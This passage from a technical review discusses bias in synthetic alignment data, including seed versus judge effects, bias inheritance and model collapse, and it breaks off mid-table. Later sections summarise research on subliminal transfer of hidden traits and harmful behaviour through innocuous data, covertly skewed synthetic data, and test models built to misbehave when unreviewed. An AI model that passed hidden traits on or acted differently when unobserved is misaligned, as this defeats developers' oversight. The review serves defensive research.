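These results show that the character isn't confined to prompts resembling the 500 used in training, which is some reassurance about gaps in those prompts. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of the handwritten prompts, because the three models also shared the assertions and the teacher, and either could explain why they became more alike. The teacher was also the judge, so its judgments may reflect the same idea of a loving assistant that it taught the models. Random user requests are mostly common ones, so a failure on a rare kind would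 hardly change an average over 25,000 answers. To isolate the effect of the handwritten prompts, a developer could have several people each write a set for the same assertions, keep everything else fixed, and compare the trained models on both common and rare requests.

### Growing preferences from a small labelled set

In the projects above, people supplied principles or assertions. Developers can also start from human judgements of particular answers and have a model extend those judgements to new answers.

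In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B both to write answers and to judge them. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written instructions and answers and on 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they took answers that people had ranked and had a model score each out of five with a short explanation. They kept its output only where its scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The model gave so many scores of four that they discarded some of those examples to make the distribution more even.

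A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts using the Self-Instruct recipe. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. The first round produced 3,964 pairs for DPO, and the improved model then produced 6,942 pairs for a second round.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model after one round beat its earlier version on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%. After the second round, it beat the first-round model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. Its judgments also agreed more closely with human rankings. But the model didn't improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

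This could be because the prompts contained too little mathematics, or because the model, as judge, couldn't tell a correct solution from a convincing wrong one. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) focuses on the second explanation and has the model assess each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the judge further, by having the model evaluate its own judgements. But it takes 20,000 prompts from Yuan and colleagues' work, and a better judge doesn't add the kinds of request those prompts lack.

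*Spread Preference Annotation* (2024) starts with a small set of human-labelled preference pairs and trains a model on them with DPO. The model then alternates between labelling new pairs and training on those labels. The seeds directly record the labellers' preferences, so if the labellers happened to prefer long answers, the model could apply that preference to every new pair it labels.

### New prompts for rejected answers

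A preference pair usually records only that an answer was wrong for one prompt. If a user asks for two bullet points and gets three good ones, the answer fails, but it would be right for someone who asked for three. A model trained only on pairs that reject such an answer may become less likely to give it to any prompt, including one that asks for three.

In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote the missing prompts. They began with prompts whose requirements software can check, had Qwen3 4B answer them, and looked for answers that met some but not all of the requirements. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a hint about what was wrong with each answer, and Qwen used the hint to correct it. They paired each correction that passed every check with the original failed answer, which produced 1,443 ordinary preference pairs.

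Gemini then tried to write a new prompt for which the failed answer would be the better one. It skipped answers with factual errors, unsafe content or missing material, since no reasonable prompt would make those right. Of the 316 new prompts that reached a separate check, 282 passed. For the prompts that passed, the training data includes the same two answers with their labels reversed.

On unseen examples, accuracy at choosing the right answer for the new prompts rose from 6.8% to 62.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on the original prompts held up. The reversed pairs also helped in long conversations in eight languages. At the third turn, training on the ordinary pairs alone lowered the average score from 69.5 to 66.1, while training on both kinds raised it to 70.5. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, the advantage of training on both kinds was about three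 points in the main run but averaged only one point in a separate check with three training runs.

Data about values contain similar cases. A blunt answer may suit someone who asks for blunt criticism of a business plan but not someone who has just lost a job. If every blunt answer in the dataset is rejected, the model may learn to avoid bluntness. But software can't check tone the way it checks bullet points, so a developer who extended the method to these cases would rely more on a model's judgement.

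### Looking for gaps during generation

Developers can look for missing prompts while they are still generating data. *Data Advisor* (2024) has a model review the safety data generated so far against a set of written principles, identify a weakness, and guide the next round to address it. If the data contain many questions about weapons but none about financial fraud, the model can request questions about fraud next. The resulting data were more varied than Self-Instruct's and improved the safety of three models without making them less useful. The reviewing model kept finding weaknesses in later rounds.

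It can only flag gaps it can detect, however, and both its principles and its training affect what it detects. If it misses a topic that the generator also misses, that topic will stay missing from the data. Methods that search a reward model's internal features for gaps are meant to avoid this problem.

Another option is to decide in advance how the items should differ. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) generated examples of five kinds of misbehaviour, such as ignoring a danger the user has mentioned, to build test models for auditing research. Each request to the generator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, contained a description of the misbehaviour, three handwritten examples, and values on several "seed axes" that the new items had to include. After expansion and filtering, each misbehaviour had about 7,200 training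 items, some of which were copies with different system prompts.

An axis is a way items can vary, with a list of possible values. For the carer's question, a developer might choose the relative's illness, the carer's country, the user's mood, and the stakes. Ten values on each of these four axes give 10,000 combinations. If the pipeline samples values evenly for 2,000 items, it draws each value about 200 times. Three seeds drawn at random couldn't come close to that coverage. But an illness left off the list may still be missing from the data, and the generator may mention a value in passing without it affecting the situation.

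Axes also don't remove other patterns from the data. In four of the five examples that Kane and colleagues print, the user gives oddly exact details: a rent of $1,850, 47 days of sobriety, 12 years without exercise, and 450 employees. These details could come from either the handwritten seeds or the generator. The researchers used the axes to increase variety, but they were studying audits and didn't compare data generated with and without the axes.

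One feature of their pairs is worth copying. Each item contains a good and a bad answer to the same message, and two system prompts that differ only in whether anyone will review the answer. The persona, task and tone of the instructions stay the same, so the model can't learn to associate the misbehaviour with any of them.

### Whether the judge matters more

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) see the judge as the main source of bias. In *Anyprefer*, they argue that a model judging its own answers amplifies its existing biases, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the scores.

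The mathematics of a simple case supports them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a judge whose score for an answer is the log of the probability that the model gives it, log π(y | x). If training matches the difference between two scores exactly, the odds of one answer over the other become

new odds = (old odds)^(1 + 1/β)

If the judge has no outside guidance, each round of DPO with β set to 1 squares the odds that the model chooses one answer over another. A model that chooses the first of two answers 60% of the time would choose it 69% of the time after one round and 84% after two, without any new information about which answer is better. In practice, judges usually follow written criteria and can disagree with the model's initial preference, and the judge that Yuan and colleagues trained came to agree more with people.

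Zhou and colleagues use separate models to generate and judge answers. In their language experiments, Llama 2 7B wrote five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o ranked them using web search and a reward model. GPT-4o then scored the quality of each pair, and the pipeline revised its prompts and tried again when the score was too low. Results improved by an average of 18.55% across five language datasets. But GPT-4o is much stronger than Llama 2 7B and could look things up, so the gain doesn't show how much harm came from sharing parameters between the generator and the judge. Using GPT-4o for both the ranking and the quality check also means that some of its biases could affect the data at both steps.

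A rough calculation helps in comparing a biased judge with a gap in the seeds. Suppose a dataset has N pairs, a share s of them concerns one topic, and the judge labels a fraction e of those pairs wrongly. The number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones is

N · s · (1 − 2e)

If 1% of 10,000 preference pairs cover a topic, a judge that mislabels 20% of those pairs produces 60 more correct labels than wrong ones. A judge that mislabels 70% of them, perhaps because it always prefers a refusal, produces 40 more wrong labels than correct ones. If the seeds omit the topic, there are no pairs on it to label, however accurate the judge is.

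A judge with a strong bias can do more damage than a gap in the seeds, because it trains the model in the wrong direction and can affect every topic at once. A missing seed mainly affects its own topic. But a developer can relabel existing pairs with another judge, while filling a gap requires new prompts and answers. A gap is also harder to notice, because checking the labels won't reveal it.

The two problems also overlap, because people often seed the judge too. Yuan and colleagues' scoring instructions award a point for answers that are clearly from an AI assistant's perspective and well organised, which rewards a certain style on every subject. The judge in *Constitutional AI* had principles and worked examples to follow. Some methods fix the labels in advance and don't use a judge.

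| Method | Where the prompts come from | Who writes the answers | What decides the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | Human-written red-team prompts, then expansion | One fine-tuned model | A judge with 16 principles and worked examples |
| Padhi and colleagues | Passages from a document | One teacher | Fixed: the answer faithful to the document |
| Maiya and colleagues | Five handwritten prompts per assertion, then expansion; LIMA | Teacher and student | Fixed: the teacher's answer |
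| Yuan and colleagues | 3,200 human-written instructions, then expansion | The model in training | The same model, trained on 1,630 judging examples |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | Prompts with checkable requirements; new prompts for failed answers | The model in training, with and without a hint | Software checks; a stronger model for the new prompts |
| Zhou and colleagues | Existing prompts | The model in training | GPT-4o with outside tools |

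None of these projects varied the seed prompts and the judge separately, so their results can't show which usually matters more. A developer could test this for a particular dataset with four small training runs, one for each combination of two seed sets and two judges. If the trained models differ more between seed sets than between judges, more work on the prompts is likely to help. The test prompts should include kinds of request that one of the seed sets lacks, or the comparison will understate the effect of the seed prompts.

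## Telling seed bias from generator bias

Suppose a developer intended about half of the carers in a generated dataset to be women, but finds that 82% are. The developer could change the seeds, the generator or the filter, but only changing the source of the skew will help much. New seeds take little effort to write, but they won't help if the generator writes about women whatever the seeds contain. Replacing the generator means producing all the data again, and the new generator may have its own skews.

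Reading the seeds isn't enough to tell whether a bias came from them or from the generator, because they may not mention the trait at all. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), language models invented people from personality test scores alone, and these people were mostly young, educated, white and Western. The scores don't specify age or race, so the models filled in these details themselves. If nine of ten seeds feature a female carer, the seeds are a likely cause of a similar skew in the output, but the generator might have produced the same skew without them.

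### Crossing two seed sets with two generators

A crossed test runs every combination of seed set and generator. The developer makes a second seed set by changing only the trait, here by rewriting some daughters as sons until half the carers are men. Both generators then expand both sets with the same instructions, settings and number of items. The developer counts the trait in each of the four batches, applies the same filter to each, and counts again.

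Call the original seeds A and the balanced seeds B, and let Y_A1 be the share of female carers that generator 1 writes from seeds A. Then

seed effect = ½ [(Y_A1 − Y_B1) + (Y_A2 − Y_B2)]

generator effect = ½ [(Y_A1 − Y_A2) + (Y_B1 − Y_B2)]

interaction = (Y_A1 − Y_B1) − (Y_A2 − Y_B2)

The interaction is the difference between the seeds' effect with one generator and their effect with the other. The table uses invented numbers to show three possible results before filtering.

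| Main finding | Seeds A, generator 1 | Seeds A, generator 2 | Seeds B, generator 1 | Seeds B, generator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed effect | 82% | 80% | 52% | 50% |
| Generator effect | 82% | 52% | 80% | 50% |
| Interaction | 82% | 76% | 78% | 50% |

In the top row, the seed effect is 30 points and the generator effect is only 2, so the developer should use the balanced seeds and can keep generator 1. The middle row shows the reverse. In the bottom row, new seeds alone lower the share by 4 points and a new generator alone lowers it by 6, but changing both lowers it by 32. A developer who tried one change at a time would conclude that neither helps much.

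With 1,000 independent items in each batch, sampling error is up to about 3 percentage points either way for the seed and generator effects and 6 for the interaction. The real uncertainty is larger because items generated from the same seeds resemble each other. A single balanced seed set may also be unusual in some other way, like the weak set of demonstrations that Honovich and colleagues found. Writing two or three versions of each set guards against this.

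Counts after filtering are better compared as odds than as shares. If the filter keeps 90% of items about women and 60% of items about men, it multiplies the odds of a female carer by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. This raises a share of 50% to 60%, but a share of 82% only to 87%, so the filter seems to distort the balanced batch more even though it changes the odds in both by the same factor. An overlap filter should also start with an empty pool for each batch, so that one batch doesn't affect what survives in the next. If the filter includes a judge model, the judge's bias will also affect the counts after filtering.

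### Adding a run without seeds

A run without seeds shows what each generator writes by default. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, describe a generator's output as a mixture of this default and the examples in its prompt. In simplified form,

output ≈ (1 − α) · default + α · seeds

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the generator follows the examples. In the invented interaction, the share of women in the seeds falls by 40 points, from 90% to 50%. Generator 1's output falls by 4 points, so its α is about 0.1, while generator 2's falls by 26, for an α of 0.65. The numbers fit defaults of 81% for generator 1 and 50% for generator 2. A run without seeds would test that prediction.

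Recasens and colleagues had four open models write rows of data, such as census and medical records, from 20 to 100 examples. They altered a known fraction of the examples and generated 5,000 rows for each setting. Even mild skews in the examples passed into the output, including skews that linked a group to an outcome. They measured how steeply the output changed as the examples changed, but did not estimate α itself. Because adding any examples, even unbiased ones, can alter the output, their baseline was a run with examples the generator had written without being shown any, rather than a run with no examples.

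### How much each source contributes

How much the prompt and the model each influence the output can differ greatly from one trait to another. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 responses to each. The choice of model explained 41% of the variation in originality, the prompt 36%, and the interaction between them 12%, with the rest due to variation between repeated runs. For the number of ideas, the model explained 51% and the prompt only 4%. Most of the prompts differed in instructions, not examples, so the percentages don't transfer to seed sets, but a developer who has tested one trait still can't assume the same balance for another.

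*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) includes a case where the effect of the prompt clearly depended on the generator. Four generators wrote training examples for small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. For one concept, a more detailed prompt raised the classifiers' score by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the generators but by only 0.03 with the fourth, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

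Tests that vary both the seeds and the generator are harder to find for value data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gave several small models the same instructions for writing value-related training documents, and tentatively recommends general-purpose generators over ones specialised for reasoning or speed. Because that comparison varies the generator but not the seeds, it can't show whether the seeds' effect depends on the generator.

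### Bias inheritance

Counting the generated items also doesn't show what a model will learn from them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of real data and deliberately biased synthetic data, then tested them. When such training passes on and strengthens bias, they call it "bias inheritance."

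They studied gender and cultural bias, and generated each with six types of prompt. The examples below are from the gender experiments.

| | One attribute stated | Several attributes stated | Attributes implied by a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A female professor | A 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture | A person called João |
| Two people, with a biography of the "outstanding" one | A man and a woman in the same job | The same, with ages and cultures added | Two names in the same job |

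The seventh prompt was a neutral request for a biography of someone in a given profession. Synthetic items made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training data. The gender experiments used 3,600 biographies from six professions, and the cultural experiments used 2,833 survey questions and answers for Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish culture. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which generated its own synthetic training items.

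Li and colleagues tested the models on ten tasks. Three concerned gender: identifying a person's profession from a biography, choosing whom to hire, and recommending a salary. The other seven concerned culture: writing stories and detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam, vulgarity, bias, and abuse.

With every type of prompt and every proportion of synthetic data, Llama became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's (p < 0.001 for the difference between the sexes). Recommended salaries rose for both, but more for men (p = 0.005). Prompts that compared two people generally reduced accuracy for women more than prompts about one person did. In hiring, Llama chose Spanish candidates more often and Arabic candidates less often.

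The cultural results were mixed. Small amounts of biased data (10% or 20%) usually made the model better at detecting hate speech, spam, and offensive or vulgar language. But they made it worse at detecting bias and abuse aimed at particular groups, and this effect grew with the proportion of biased data. In stories, negative descriptions of Arabic characters increased at 20% and 50%, while those of Spanish characters decreased.

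Other models didn't all shift the same way. Four Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, moved towards men as Llama had, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. GPT-4o mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model moved towards women. The GPT-4o mini result came from a much larger experiment that replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with synthetic ones. Li and colleagues suspect that alignment training had made GPT-4o mini more sensitive to gender bias. If so, prompt and model interact, and the same kind of prompt can shift two models in opposite directions.

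Li and colleagues observed three mismatches alongside the harm and offer them as conjectures about its cause. Llama's answers to value questions differed from people's survey answers, particularly for Arabic and Chinese culture. The generated data were unbalanced between groups. Generated texts also mostly occupied a different region of the model's internal representation from real texts.

Unbalanced groups don't easily explain why accuracy fell for women. Given the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including professor and software engineer. A developer who had only counted women and men would have expected accuracy to rise for women. The cause was probably how the biographies described women, or what the model already associated with them.

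Comparing types of prompt at the same proportion of synthetic data isolates the effect of the prompts, because the generator and the amount of synthetic data stay fixed. Comparisons between proportions are harder to interpret because the total stayed the same, so more synthetic data also meant fewer real examples. Comparisons between models are harder still, because each model mainly trained on its own writing. When GPT-4o mini and Llama shift in opposite directions, the cause could be what they wrote or how they learned from it. None of the experiments crosses different seed sets with different generators while keeping the trained model fixed. A developer can add this comparison by training four copies of one model, one on each batch from the crossed test, and measuring the trait in all four.

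### Three attempts to reduce inherited bias

Li and colleagues tried three remedies, none of which changes the seeds or the generator. The simplest puts a warning in front of each synthetic text that it may contain bias. Another masks the evidence, replacing names and cultural labels with a placeholder and "he" or "she" with "they". The last adds a penalty to training:

L_align = (average of φ over real items − average of φ over synthetic items)²

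Here φ is the model's internal representation of an item, and the penalty pulls the two averages together.

| Remedy | Worked best for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Identifying professions | Helped hiring decisions only a little, at 5% synthetic data |
| Masking | Small proportions of synthetic data and openly stated bias | Generally the weakest on gender tasks; can remove useful context |
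| Penalty | Salary and hiring recommendations | Some types of bias still did harm at 50% synthetic data |

No remedy worked well against cultural bias from prompts that named a single culture. With GPT-4o mini, masking raised men's salaries and hiring rates again, but a gap between men and women remained.

Because the penalty compares average representations, it can miss differences in how two sets of texts treat particular groups. It also takes the real data as the standard, so it would preserve any bias those data contain. Masking removes only what someone has listed, and a biography can still imply a person's sex through the career it describes. If a crossed test has found the source of the bias, changing the seeds or the generator seems a better first step than treating the data afterwards. Delay can make the bias worse if the data will be reused. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* found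 that gender-occupation bias can grow over repeated rounds of training.

### Traits that the data never mention

Some traits can pass from a generator to a trained model without appearing in the data. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning in 2025. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same starting model, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed that behaviour on through numbers.

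Gisler and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary prose. A teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for a certain animal, repeatedly paraphrased 1,000 sentences, and a judge model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student model, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, was trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. A control student was trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the preference. Some seed sentences had nothing to do with animals, and others insulted the preferred animal. For dolphins and eagles, the experiment tested both kinds of seed with both teachers. The table shows the effect of the teacher's preference, in percentage points, on how often the student named the animal.

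| Sentences to paraphrase | Dolphin | Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to animals | +19.1 | +11.1 |
| Hostile to the animal | +18.1 | +12.8 |

The content of the seeds made almost no difference. Student models learned a preference for dolphins from a thousand sentences about how unpleasant dolphins are, provided that a teacher model with that preference had paraphrased them. The same sentences had no significant effect when a neutral teacher paraphrased them.

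This is why a developer can't find the problem by inspecting the seeds, or fix it by balancing them. The trait isn't in the seeds, and each generated item is faithful and harmless on its own. The difference is in how often the teacher picks one acceptable wording or number over another, and these small differences run through the whole dataset. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the number experiment and trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. The classifier scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. Counting pandas in the four batches of a crossed test would give zero for every batch.

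Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how such data can carry a preference. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which the researchers calculated by averaging the difference between its activity with and without the instruction. When a student trains on the numbers the teacher then writes, the student's activity shifts in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activity as it wrote, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

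The explanation also accounts for the effect's main limit, which is that the student usually has to share the teacher's starting model. The direction that represents a liking for cats in one model represents something else in another. For example, a direction taken from OLMo made Qwen's number sequences harder to predict. But in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), specially selected subsets of preference pairs increased flattery or harmful behaviour in several different student models.

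Transfer is uneven even when teacher and student match. Gisler and colleagues found strong transfer for only two of five animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral, and some animals became less popular after training. Blank and colleagues found that the preference transferred when they trained a small set of added parameters but not when they trained the whole model. Most of these experiments gave the teacher an explicit, exaggerated preference, and a generator's ordinary leanings may be too weak to transfer this way.

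### Separating the teacher from the text

In ordinary expansion, the generator both writes the text and supplies the behaviour that the student imitates. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated these two roles in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* by using distillation. In this method, the student learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word in a text that another model may have written. They made one Qwen3 14B model give harmful answers when tutoring on medicine and another when summarising sports texts. Each then served as the teacher, the writer or both, with the same prompts throughout. The table shows how often the student gave harmful answers, averaged over four kinds of task.

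| Teacher | Medical model wrote the text | Sports model wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Changing the teacher made a difference of about 38 points on average, compared with 1 to 4 points for changing the writer. The teacher also determined which tasks the student got wrong.

The choice of prompts strongly affected how much misalignment passed from teacher to student. Llama students trained on misaligned teachers' answers to a broad mix of everyday prompts gave harmful answers 57.6% of the time. Those trained on answers to mathematics problems did so 25.6% of the time, despite six times as many prompts per round. The untrained model's rate was 6.7%. Seeds can therefore limit how much of a generator's hidden behaviour reaches the student, even when they are not the source of that behaviour.

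The instructions around the seeds can also bias the data. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, a study of covertly skewed synthetic data, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the generation prompt contributed more to the targeted bias than the teacher's general misalignment did. Developers should therefore record the complete prompt, including any system prompt, with the seeds.

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the generator for unwanted traits. Choosing a generator from a different model family than the student should also block most subliminal transfer, but it won't remove bias that is visible in the text. Cleaning the data afterwards is less certain to work. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that tracing a trait back to individual training items doesn't reliably remove it. *Defence against the dark arts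 of distillation* (2026) reports more success with a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming task performance. Tests of the trained model should cover more than the trait that prompted the concern, because related preferences tend to rise with it, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found for cities, animals and colours.

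## Reusing generated examples as seeds

A pipeline can reuse its output in two ways. Generated items can join the pool of demonstrations. In Self-Instruct, for example, two of the eight demonstrations in each prompt were generated. This changes w, the frequency with which the pipeline uses each set of demonstrations, but not the generator. Developers can also train the next generator on the generated items, which changes p, the probability that it writes a given item. A small skew can grow over several rounds in either case, and keeping human-written demonstrations in the prompt doesn't protect equally well against both.

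### A toy model of feedback

Suppose a share h of the human seeds has some trait, such as a moralising last sentence. Let s(t) be the trait's share of the items generated in round t, starting from s(0) = h, and let a be the human-written share of the demonstrations. A toy model of feedback through the pool is

s(t+1) = g · [a h + (1 − a) s(t)]

The expression in brackets is the trait's share of the demonstrations. The gain, g, is the factor by which the generator raises or lowers that share. If g(1 − a) is below 1, the trait settles at

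s* = g a h / [1 − g(1 − a)]

With h = 0.10, g = 1.1 and Self-Instruct's mix of demonstrations (a = 0.75), the share settles near 0.114, just above the 0.11 reached after one round. With no human demonstrations (a = 0), the share grows by a tenth every round and reaches about 0.26 after ten. The table gives the long-run share for other values, again starting from 0.10.

| Human share of demonstrations | Gain 0.9 | Gain 1.1 | Gain 1.5 |
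|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.7% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| 25% | 6.9% | 15.7% | Keeps growing |
| None | Falls to zero | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

To stop a trait from growing without limit, the human share has to exceed 1 − 1/g, where g is the gain. This threshold is 9% for a gain of 1.1 and 33% for a gain of 1.5.

The model holds only for small shares and a constant gain. With a = 0 and g = 1.1, it gives an impossible share above 100% after 25 rounds. Real gains probably change as the trait spreads. If a generator mixes its own default with what the demonstrations show, as Recasens and colleagues describe, the gain falls to 1 when the trait reaches the default share. Without human demonstrations, the data then drift to the generator's default, whatever the seeds contained. For example, if the trait's share is 30% by default and 10% in the seeds, and the generator weights the two equally,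 the trait ends at 30% without human demonstrations and at 21% when three quarters of the demonstrations are human. Before a long run, a developer could measure the trait over two or three short rounds to see whether it is closer to constant gain or to drift toward the default.

### Losing rare kinds by chance

Rare kinds of item can vanish even when the generator has no preference against them. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, compares this to genetic drift, in which a small population loses rare gene variants by chance. A kind with share p is missing from a batch of M items with probability (1 − p)^M, the same formula as for a random draw of seeds. Its expected share stays the same from one round to the next, but if each batch completely replaces the last, a kind that is missing once can't come back.

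Repeated rounds make this loss much more likely. Suppose each round has 1,000 examples and one kind of example starts at 0.5%, or five examples on average. It has a 0.7% chance of disappearing in the first round and about a 42% chance of having disappeared by the tenth. For a kind that starts at 0.1%, the chances are 37% and 84%.

Riis's proofs apply to simple models that count word sequences and give unseen ones a probability of zero. A large language model can still write a kind of request that has disappeared from its demonstrations, so losing that kind from the pool is less final. The loss becomes harder to reverse when the model also trains on the narrowed data. In a simple self-training experiment in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025), collapse started at about the time predicted for random resampling alone to eliminate the first item. *A Probabilistic Perspective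 on Model Collapse* (2025) found that biased estimation speeds up collapse, so a gain below 1 and bad luck can together remove a rare kind of request.

Filters can counter this drift. In Riis's model, filters that reward quality, correctness or novelty preserve structure that unfiltered reuse would erase, while filters that favour resemblance to existing text don't. Filtering can also reduce variety. When Riis trained a small model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and reused its output for ten rounds, selecting words likely to lead to workable continuations kept the model from falling back on generic short phrases but made the text more repetitive.

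### Model collapse, and what happens to the old data

Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality and variety in models trained on earlier models' output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made it widely known. The paper found that indiscriminate training on generated text causes irreversible defects. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises the 2024 paper's account of two stages, in which errors first accumulate and the model drifts from the original data, and uncommon events later disappear permanently.

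Many of the early experiments replaced the old data in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with accumulation, which keeps the original data and adds each new batch. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size for the next model's training. Error on unseen stories rose when the new set replaced the old one, but stayed the same or fell when the sets accumulated.

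Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested replacement with an all-synthetic set that grew at the same rate. Performance still declined, but more slowly. The original stories therefore mattered as well as the amount of text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment didn't test the effect of human writing.

A simplified case, in which each linear model learns from the previous one's outputs, explains the difference. Replacement adds the same amount of error in every round. With accumulation, round i adds at most 1/i² of that amount, because the new data are a shrinking part of the total. The error can therefore never exceed

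1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times that of the first model. By the tenth model, error is ten times the original with replacement, about 2.9 times with a growing all-synthetic set, and at most 1.5 times with accumulation. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) likewise describes keeping the original data and all later synthetic data as a way to avoid collapse.

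Generated data can lose detail even when the error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation with a model that generates faces, major differences such as gender remained, but glasses and accessories disappeared. Alignment data might similarly keep its main topics but lose the unusual circumstances within them.

Researchers still disagree about how much human data is enough, partly because they define collapse differently. *Position* (2025) notes that the human share also tends towards zero under accumulation, yet error stays bounded, so a fixed human share isn't strictly necessary. It also quotes the opposing view that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. The two views are compatible if "collapse" means error that grows without limit in the first and any lasting loss compared with training on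 real data in the second.

The newest work hasn't settled how much human data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that small, fixed proportions are insufficient while larger amounts can work, and it looks for a bound on the amount required. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, recommend watching for a rising probability of common words, fewer distinct phrases, and early failures on rare subjects. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes keeping human data in the training mix as the standard remedy. This is easy when the human data are a seed set of a few hundred items, but a few hundred seeds among 50,000 generated items give much weaker protection against collapse than the original data in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment, which made up half the mix after one round.

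Counting rare items isn't enough to confirm that they have survived. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained an image generator on a mix of real pictures and its own slightly altered output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Images of other items had drifted into the loosely bounded category, while typical bags had drifted away from its centre. If text behaves similarly, questions could still be labelled as dementia care after most of them have become general questions about ageing.

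### Five rounds of generated biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* followed a social bias through repeated training. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. Then, for five rounds, the model wrote a new set of biographies, which replaced the previous set, and was trained on it.

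The experiment compared two kinds of seed. In the first version, the model continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens. In the second, it was given three human-written biographies from one profession, newly drawn each time, and wrote another. Every prompt in both versions contained human text, so the toy model's parameter *a* stayed at 1. In the first version, human text also made up almost half of the average finished biography. Any growth in bias therefore had to come through the language model's weights, which the toy model leaves out.

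Before starting the rounds, the researchers measured how closely the continuations followed their openings:

ΔW = W(model continuations, openings) − W(human continuations, openings)

The Wasserstein distance, W, measures how far one set of embeddings would have to move to match another. A negative ΔW means that the model stays closer to the openings than people do. ΔW was negative at most temperatures and opening lengths, particularly at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6. At 1.2, it became positive for longer openings, which means the model moved further from them than people do. Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 gave the text closest to human continuations, and the researchers chose 0.9 for the training rounds. Demonstrations produced an equally varied vocabulary at 0.9, but the biographies were less like the human ones.

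The main measure of bias came from a test in which the model read a real biography and chose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The gap score is

G = √[(1/28) Σ_c (A_c,men − A_c,women)²]

where A_c,men is the percentage of men in profession c whom the model classifies correctly. Squaring the differences prevents a bias against male nurses from cancelling one against female attorneys. The table compares the gap with the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. A control model kept training on the human biographies, for four further rounds.

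| Round | Gap: openings | Gap: demonstrations | Gap: human text only | MMLU: openings | MMLU: demonstrations | MMLU: human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
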